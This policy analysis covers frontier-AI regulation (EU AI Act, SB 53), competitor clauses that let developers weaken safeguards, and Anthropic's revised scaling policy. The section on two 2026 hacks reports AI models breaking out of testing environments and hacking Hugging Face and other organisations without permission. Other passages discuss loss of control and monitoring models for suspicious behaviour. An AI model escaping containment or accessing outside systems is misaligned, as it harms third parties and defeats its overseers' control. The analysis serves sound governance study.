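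The problem may be smaller in practice than in theory. The threshold of 10^25 operations stays fixed until the Commission changes it, so an older model above it would not drop out merely because a rival overtook it. But training methods keep improving, so developers can reach the same abilities with less computation. A model below the threshold could then match an older one above it, and the Commission would have to notice and designate it individually.

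The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Signatories must always examine four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They are also instructed to consider whether a risk grows with a model's reach, compounds other risks or would be hard to reverse. These are useful questions about the wider system, but each company answers them for its own model.

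The European Commission lists 21 companies as full signatories of the Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the Commission's list. Unlike the earlier pledges, the Code is backed by a law that companies must obey even if they refuse to sign.

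### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, is narrower than the European law and relies more on disclosure. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Like the Seoul text, the law lets a company decide how much risk it will accept, but under SB 53 a company that breaks its own published rules can face a penalty.

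| Instrument | Companies with duties | Models covered | Main demand | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 signatories | Above the industry frontier or the company's own best | Test, secure and report | None |
| Seoul commitments | 20 signatories | At or above the level of the most advanced | Publish and keep to risk thresholds | None |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Up to 3% of yearly sales |
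| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Above 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This makes the law easier to enforce, because an investigator can look for one event and one model. The definition also leaves out harm that builds up over many small events, or from many companies' models, however large the total.

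One provision covers the industry as a whole by requiring the state's emergency office to publish, from 2027, an anonymised yearly summary of the incident reports it receives. A rise in incidents across the industry would be better evidence of total risk than any company's framework, provided companies report honestly and the definition of an incident is not too strict. The definition may well be too strict, because it mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so an agent that hacks another company without hurting anyone could go unreported.

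### Four levels of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues support their objection to the Act's definition with criteria from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: large-scale harm, harm to institutions that exceeds the sum of individual losses, effects that are hard to reverse, and connections that let one failure set off others. A model of middling capability can meet all of these criteria if it is used in the wrong place. The paper distinguishes four levels at which this might happen.

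At the single-model level, employers, lenders and online platforms might all use one model that is biased against some group, so that people in that group are rejected wherever they apply. At the multi-model level, trading programs with similar designs could all sell at once on bad news and turn a fall in prices into a crash.

The third level covers models inside large platforms. The paper's example is Grok, xAI's model, which produced sexual images of real people without their consent on the social network X. The platform could spread the images far faster than the model could alone. At the fourth level, public institutions use models in their decisions. A police force that sends patrols where past arrests were most common will make more arrests there, and the new arrests seem to confirm the model's prediction.

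None of these examples comes near the threshold for catastrophe, and much of the paper is about discrimination and false information. The levels still help in thinking about larger harms, because they show where responsibility becomes hard to assign. At the single-model level, the company to hold accountable is obvious, and Europe's Digital Services Act already requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose. At the multi-model level, each developer can test its own model, but finding out whether rivals' models share a flaw would require access to all of them.

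Hacker and colleagues propose reforms that address some of this. They want the Act to define systemic risk separately from deciding which companies should have extra duties. Lawmakers could then recognise a risk from smaller models and still spare small developers the paperwork. Hacker and colleagues also want regulators to examine models and platforms together, since assessing each alone would miss what the combination can do.

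There are strong reasons to keep legal duties specific, as the Act does. A regulator can fine a company for failing to test its model, but it has no single company to fine for a correlation between ten companies' models. Courts also need to know what a company should have done differently. If systemic risk covered every large social effect of AI, a developer might have to answer for decisions by banks, police forces and voters it doesn't control. Someone still needs to monitor the risks that these specific duties leave out.

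### Two hacks and the companies behind them

Events in the summer of 2026 show the company-level approach at its strongest. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

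The Commission asked both companies for information that autumn. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, based on Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

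These harms trace to two named companies, each of which trained the model and ran it in an environment that failed to contain it. OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face with better containment, whatever Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek did, and no rival would have carried out the attack in its place. Company-level rules can help prevent harms like these because they place a duty on the people who could have stopped them. A large fine would also give those people and their competitors a reason to be more careful.

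The Act does not apply to models that a company uses for "research, development or prototyping" before placing them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains, so some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over the tests. But Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, and people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If those lawyers are right, lawmakers could close the gap by extending the same company-level duties to internal testing. SB 53 already does this partly, by requiring large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

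Two separate investigations might miss why similar failures happened at two competitors within months of each other. It could be coincidence, or both companies could have built test environments for weaker models and kept using them too long. Pressure to test quickly could also have played a part. The AI Office is in a reasonable position to find out. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office had sent its first requests to developers of the most advanced models around the world, asking, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape.

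### Stopping together

Some problems are hard for a company to solve alone, even if it wants to. A developer that pauses alone loses money and influence, and its rivals still reach the same capabilities a little later. In 2026, leaders of several frontier developers said they would support a pause if others stopped too.

If AI company leaders mean it when they promise to stop once everyone else stops, the obstacle is coordination, because each company would prefer a joint pause to a race but none wants to go first. It is hard to tell whether they mean it, since the promise doesn't require them to do anything as long as another developer continues, and "everyone" presumably includes Chinese developers that none of these leaders can speak for. A more convincing statement would say which companies have to stop, what exactly they would stop doing, and who would check.

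Negotiating such an agreement could be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, since customers usually end up with worse products or higher prices. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court held that the law does not allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous.

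Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety with each other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

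An obvious difficulty with the claim is that saying "we would stop if they did" differs from agreeing to stop. Companies also have broad freedom to ask the government for rules, even rules that would restrict competition. But a lawsuit can discourage talks even if it fails. A cautious company lawyer might now advise executives to say less to one another about the pace of development, even though that pace is one of the main things a company cannot fix by itself.

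Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their preference makes sense for exchanging test results, warnings about attacks and containment methods. American regulators gave similar guidance in 2014, when they told companies that antitrust law should not get in the way of sharing information about cyber threats. An exemption could do harm if companies used safety talks to divide up the market or keep out new competitors, and people outside the business group's panel share that concern.

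Guidance would help much less with a joint pause. Regulators can explain how the law applies to an agreement to hold back products, but they cannot make an illegal agreement legal. A pause covering every developer would be safer legally if a government ordered it, and safer in practice too, because no company could decline to join.

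## Company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a rival's are weaker

As long as no rule binds every developer, each company has to decide how careful to be when its competitors may be less careful. Several companies state in their safety frameworks that they may weaken their safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. Of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) measured their own risk against competitors' models, explicitly or by implication.

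The six companies' policies differ a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic both said outright that they might lower their safeguards. Microsoft said only that it considers how much a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with "existing tools", which may or may not include rivals' models. All six policies therefore leave room for weaker safeguards, but some of the companies may never have intended to weaken theirs.

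### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta allow

Of these three companies, OpenAI attaches the most conditions. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. If another developer releases a model that is dangerous in one of these areas without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of its own models in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. These conditions constrain OpenAI if it applies them honestly, though Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out.

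OpenAI's requirements to tell the public and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's do not apply to its ordinary review before a release. In that review, an internal group decides whether the planned safeguards are good enough. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and how well those companies protect them. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore change a close decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards.

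OpenAI is now revising the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI promised a broader approach and some involvement of outside organisations, but did not mention the competitor clause. In September it still used the existing framework to assess Astra, the first model it rated at its highest level of capability, Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the case for release on OpenAI's own safeguards. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI did not argue that rivals' models were just as dangerous. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as still in progress, so the clause of April 2025 was still in place.

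In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but the April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lets reviewers consider rivals' models when they decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. If another public model is equally capable and has less effective safeguards, reviewers may count this as a reason to think that releasing Google's model will add little risk. They may also accept security for the model's weights that only matches what others provide for similar models. A rival's release cannot change the thresholds for misuse, because the company defines them relative to a world without generative AI.

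Google DeepMind does not promise to announce such a decision or to stay more protective than the rival. Its comparison is narrower than OpenAI's in one respect, because it does not list the safeguards on other companies' models among the factors for judging misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

Meta's framework of February 2025 made its highest risk level depend on what other models could do. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model reached that level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Two companies with equally dangerous models could both have stayed below it, since neither model was indispensable. In the April 2026 version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model generally crosses a threshold if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whatever else is on the market. One part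 of the highest level still uses the old test, for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe once released. Meta also evaluates a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies', to anticipate risks and choose safeguards. Overall, the revision made Meta's thresholds depend less on rivals' models, but it also removed the company's instruction to stop development.

### The case for a competitor clause

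The companies' reasoning is worth considering. Suppose a careless rival releases a model that is as good as OpenAI's at finding and exploiting security flaws. A criminal whom OpenAI turns away could use the rival's model instead. OpenAI's safeguards would then stop few attacks, perhaps none, but would still cost money and annoy customers.

Strict safeguards can have large drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. It also expects Astra's safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. If attackers have unrestricted use of an equally capable model while defenders face refusals, strict safeguards could conceivably make the world less safe. They could also drive ordinary customers to a less careful company, which would then have more money to build its next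 model.

Other fields also judge new risks against existing ones. Under a principle in European transport regulation, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. When several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. But the transport rule uses existing systems to set a minimum standard, whereas a competitor clause lets a company weaken its safeguards because a rival's system is badly protected. Virus laboratories also work under strict outside supervision. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

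### Verifying a claim about a rival

A company would have to establish three things to use its clause honestly, and Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how to establish them.

A company that wants to weaken its safeguards because a rival's are weaker would first have to show that the rival's model has a dangerous capability. If it overestimates the model, it will weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist. Developers find this hard to judge even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model required them. In 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after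 the Hugging Face breach* (2026). With a rival's model, a company may have little evidence except published test results, which may exaggerate the model's abilities or come from incompatible tests. Joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic have tried, would help.

The company would next have to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and others do not show up in a model's answers. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a rival's model learns that the model failed to refuse, but not whether the rival would have noticed the request and closed the account later. Two companies may also use different methods and get equally good results.

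Finally, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. OpenAI's test is whether the increase would be "meaningful", and Anthropic's was whether it would be "small", but neither clause gives a figure. To decide which safeguards to relax and how far, a company would also need to know how much each one reduces risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure this, even for their own products.

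Errors can build up across the three steps. A company with an independent 80% chance of getting each step right would get all three right only about half the time. The errors are also likely to favor invoking the clause, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to believe that its rival's model is powerful, that the rival's safeguards are poor and that its own change would be harmless.

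### When total misuse risk would stay the same

Even if the company has judged its rival correctly, whether its own safeguards still protect anyone depends on how people who want to do harm choose between models. Williams and colleagues give three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay constant, and they doubt that any of them holds.

One condition is that people who want to do harm know that the badly protected model exists and can help them. Many may not know, because evidence of its dangerous capabilities may not be public. Someone planning an attack might use the best-known model, even if a less famous one would help more. If the company behind the best-known model lowers its safeguards, it could give real help to a person who would never have found the alternative.

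Switching models would also have to be cheap and easy. Moving from one chatbot to another usually takes minutes, but running an open-weight model may require expensive hardware and some technical skill. A would-be attacker who knows how to get good work out of one company's model may not bother to switch, or may do worse after switching. Safeguards that only delay or discourage some attackers still prevent some attacks.

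Williams and colleagues think the condition least likely to hold is that an attacker gains nothing extra by using two models together. Models have different strengths, so a combination can do more harm than any one of them alone. A company that removes its safeguards because a dangerous model is already available may therefore give attackers a capability that the other model lacked.

The case for weaker safeguards also depends on the rival's model staying available and badly protected. A rival that keeps its model on its own servers could soon fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, which would remove the justification for the weaker safeguards. Yet none of the three companies' clauses commits it to restoring its safeguards within a fixed time. The case is stronger when the rival has published its model's weights.

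Despite these doubts, the companies' reasoning holds in some cases. If a well-known open-weight model were as capable as OpenAI's in one dangerous area and easy to run, most attackers could get what they wanted from it, and strict safeguards at OpenAI might do very little in that area. The clause is reasonable for that situation, but its wording covers many others.

### Why accidents and loss of control add up

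The companies' argument assumes that a criminal who can use one model does not need the other. That reasoning does not cover accidents, because a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users. If a second company removes its protections against such advice, it puts its users at risk too. The number of people at risk therefore grows with the number of people using badly protected models.

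Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, follows the same pattern. If one badly protected model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, adding a second model with the same, independent chance nearly doubles the total risk. Williams and colleagues also suggest that escaped models might exchange code or amplify one another's harmful behaviour, which would make the total risk greater than the sum of the individual risks, though this is more speculative.

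Google DeepMind therefore sensibly leaves rivals out of its misalignment factors. OpenAI's clause has no such limit. It applies to every danger the framework tracks, and to safeguards against a misaligned model as well as those against malicious users. Taken literally, OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out almost any relaxation of the safeguards against misalignment. But OpenAI decides for itself whether that condition is met, and restricting the clause to misuse would be simpler.

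### Slow and sudden erosion

Even if every company judged its rivals correctly and none was reckless, competitor clauses could still gradually reduce safety across the industry. Suppose, for illustration, that six companies take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each considers a 5% increase in the current level of risk too small to matter. The first company raises the risk from 1.00 to 1.05. The second treats 1.05 as the baseline and raises the risk to about 1.10. After the sixth company's turn, the risk is 34% higher than at the start.

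| Rounds completed | Decisions taken | Total risk (start = 1) | Increase each company approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.34 | 5% |
| 2 | 12 | 1.80 | 5% |
| 3 | 18 | 2.41 | 5% |
| 4 | 24 | 3.23 | 5% |

After four rounds the risk is about 3.2 times its original level, although no company ever approved a single increase of more than 5%. This happens because each company measures its increase against the current level of risk, which keeps rising. If every company had to keep the total within 5% of the original level, the second company would have to stop, because its change would take the total to 10.25% above that level. A fixed baseline would let the first company use up the whole allowance and leave nothing for the others, but it would at least force someone to decide who gets to add risk.

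With the same models, the process could not go on as long as it does in the example, because a company can remove a safeguard only once and the risk cannot rise above what it would be with no safeguards. But more capable models keep arriving, and companies must decide again how much protection each generation needs. The example also holds only if each relaxation adds risk. If a company's change added none, no risk would accumulate, so it matters that such a claim is hard to verify.

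Safeguards could weaken suddenly if one company releases a very capable model with few safeguards, perhaps to catch up with the leaders, and several competitors invoke the clauses that let them weaken their own at about the same time. They would all be comparing themselves with the same model, so the least responsible developer would in effect set the industry's standard. This could take weeks, whereas slow erosion might take years. It would also be much easier to see, and an attentive government might have a chance to step in.

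OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to address this danger, but it may still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and the rival's stop 50. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60 and still be the more protective of the two, but it would then let through 40 of every 100 dangerous requests instead of 1. If the rival weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could do the same.

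Public acknowledgement is the best of OpenAI's conditions because it helps outsiders notice what is happening. It could also make safeguards weaken faster across companies. Once OpenAI announces that it has relaxed its safeguards and shares the evidence, the next company can point to a second competitor and can much more easily prove that this competitor's safeguards are weaker.

### "It would have happened anyway"

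The competitor clauses rest on the claim that a company that removes a safeguard has not caused a harm that would have happened anyway. Courts are familiar with this argument and do not always accept it. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two of the mines is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. Each owner can truthfully say that the man would have fallen ill even if he had never worked at its mine, because he would still have worked at the other four. If a court accepted this argument from every owner, nobody would be liable for a disease that the five had caused together.

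Each owner mistakenly treats the negligence of the other four as fixed, even though their excuses depend on his misconduct just as his depends on theirs. One careful owner would have made no difference, but four would have saved the worker's life, so the law has good reason not to let each of those four cite the other three as an excuse for doing nothing.

English courts faced a related problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several men had developed mesothelioma after more than one employer negligently exposed them to asbestos. Medical science could not identify which employer's fibres had started the disease. Claimants must usually prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's negligence, and the men and their families could not prove this against any particular employer. The Court of Appeal rejected their claims, but the House of Lords, then the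 country's highest court, held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk of the disease.

*Fairchild* dealt with uncertainty about who had caused the harm, while in the five-mines example everyone knows that no single mine was necessary. American courts have dealt with the second problem in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire before reaching the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire might have done the same damage alone.

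Courts and legislators have also disagreed about how much each contributor should pay. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, letting victims recover the full amount from any one responsible employer, which could then seek contributions from the others. The difference matters most to victims when some of the employers have gone bankrupt.

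An AI company might still win such a case. An employer has a clear duty to protect its workers, whereas a developer's duty to a stranger harmed by a criminal using its model is much less certain. English judges have also treated *Fairchild* as a narrow exception. But a company that had used a competitor clause could hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because it would have identified the danger, put safeguards in place and then removed some of them.

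If OpenAI invoked its clause, the public acknowledgement it would have to make would be valuable evidence for anyone who later sued, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company never to invoke it. That would be a good result if OpenAI kept its safeguards as they were, but not if it took account of rivals' weaker safeguards in its ordinary release reviews instead, where it has not promised to disclose doing so.

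## Anthropic's 2026 change to its scaling policy

Anthropic once had a competitor clause much like OpenAI's. In February 2026 it went further and dropped its general commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready. It said the danger depends on all developers together, which critics of grading companies one at a time also argue. Anthropic concluded from this that it should promise less on its own.

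### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy took effect in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and listed protections for each level. The policy's central promise, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This promise held regardless of what other developers did, with a narrow exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments.

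Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer, even an ordinary competitor, had passed or was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic itself added little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

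Two smaller revisions followed in 2025, and on 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

| Version | Took effect | If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | What rivals' conduct can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause | Restrictions may loosen in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | Do not train or deploy | Safeguards may drop if a rival passes a threshold with weaker ones |
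| 3.0 to 3.4 | February to July 2026 | No general duty to pause | A duty to delay applies if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all its close rivals are careful |

Since the 2026 change, Anthropic may continue unless particular conditions hold, whereas older versions of the policy required it to stop unless an exception applied.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, narrowed the threshold for AI-accelerated research and let Anthropic restrict fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees. That version was still current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026) examined the policy in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

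### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can bring about the result that all of them would prefer. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Fortune (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while its competitors continued.

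Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The October 2024 exception would already have let it respond to a careless rival. Under the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic is also no longer committed to pausing when nobody can tell how careful its rivals are.

The new policy has one column for what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens and another for what it thinks every developer should do. For models that could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which it expects to meet its recommendation for the industry. The gap is larger for models that could replace the few experts able to design a new kind of weapon. For these, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to resist well-funded attackers, roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the RAND research institute. But Anthropic itself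 plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and give policymakers ideas for detecting such threats.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated public goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". One goal was to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that the Roadmap leads to progress, although a company that chooses its own goals can leave out those it expects to miss.

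The most useful addition for judging total risk is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers the company's released models and some that only its staff use. It must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk that rivals' models already pose.

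If Anthropic judges the risk across the industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must set out the benefits of continuing and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer can normally approve a report, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if this marginal reasoning plays a major role.

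According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust's members have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. That makes them a better check than the chief executive alone. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same share documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

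These rules partly solve the problem of the moving baseline, because regular statements of absolute risk would let readers see the level rise. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main conclusions in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", so a reader in 2028 won't know whether "low" still means what it meant in 2026.

### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to the policy sets out three scenarios in which competitors' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level of capability can make such an argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their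 protections, and delay until it does. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay.

The policy leaves a gap in the case that worries people most, when several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, three with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it doesn't have a clear lead and not all its rivals are careful. A rival that kept its safeguards secret could have the same effect, because Anthropic needs strong evidence that every competitor is careful. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

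"Highly capable" is also defined narrowly, covering only models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that gave a novice serious help with a biological weapon, but did not speed up AI research, would not trigger either duty to delay. Anthropic would still have its planned protections for such a model, but it does not promise in the appendix to hold the model back if those protections failed.

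### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The threshold for automated research marks the point at which AI dramatically speeds up its own improvement. This is short of the extreme case, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, where a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if the pace of progress doubles, or if the company expects it to, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. If models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, a doubled pace would mean an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

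On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that Anthropic had written a day earlier that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but outsiders have little information to check them with. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

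Anthropic may have been close to the threshold for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, compared with the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

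Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. At this stage, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, test its models systematically for hidden bad tendencies, and have outsiders review its Risk Reports. It recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry, under which each developer should make a strong argument that even leading states could not steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own chief executive could not misuse them. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting that standard alone.

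Version 2.2 also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and under that version Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model that crossed it without the required safeguards. Nine months after the rewrite, the lost commitment had become relevant to a real decision. The determination's effect under the new rules is unclear, because the competitor scenarios and the requirement for outside review depend on a particular model crossing the threshold, and Anthropic based its announcement on models it had not yet built. Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications. Its next Risk Report is due by February 2027, and the policy requires Anthropic to state there whether it believes it meets its own recommendations.

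Then, on 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay anyway, in an essay by Amodei that followed up his September call for a slowdown (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

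### Does a pause by one company help?

Anthropic's argument works only if its rivals would continue at about the same pace after Anthropic stopped, and if its presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its own models add.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic and three rivals each carry an independent 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 3.9%. If Anthropic stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3.0%. For the pause to leave the world worse off, it would have to push each rival's risk above 1.33%, perhaps because they could no longer learn from Anthropic's safety research. If Anthropic's own risk were only 0.5%, the break-even figure would be about 1.17%. The argument against pausing is therefore stronger for a careful company than for a careless one, but even a careful company's absence would have to raise its rivals' risk noticeably.

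The evidence on whether rivals would follow Anthropic is mixed. Eleven other companies published frameworks after Anthropic did, and GovAI notes that such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Competitors may have copied the exceptions too, since Anthropic added its competitor clause some months before Google DeepMind and OpenAI did. This order suggests that Anthropic may have more influence than it assumes in its argument, but it doesn't prove copying, because all three companies faced similar pressures. Writing a policy also takes little effort, and rivals who copied the document might not copy a pause that would lose them customers.

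Anthropic can reasonably claim that being at the frontier has safety benefits. It has published more research on extreme risks than any other company in the AI Safety Index, and some of that research requires very capable models. But a company that paused training could still study its existing models, so most of these benefits would fade gradually. Each strong model Anthropic releases also pressures its rivals to hurry, and that has to be weighed against the benefits.

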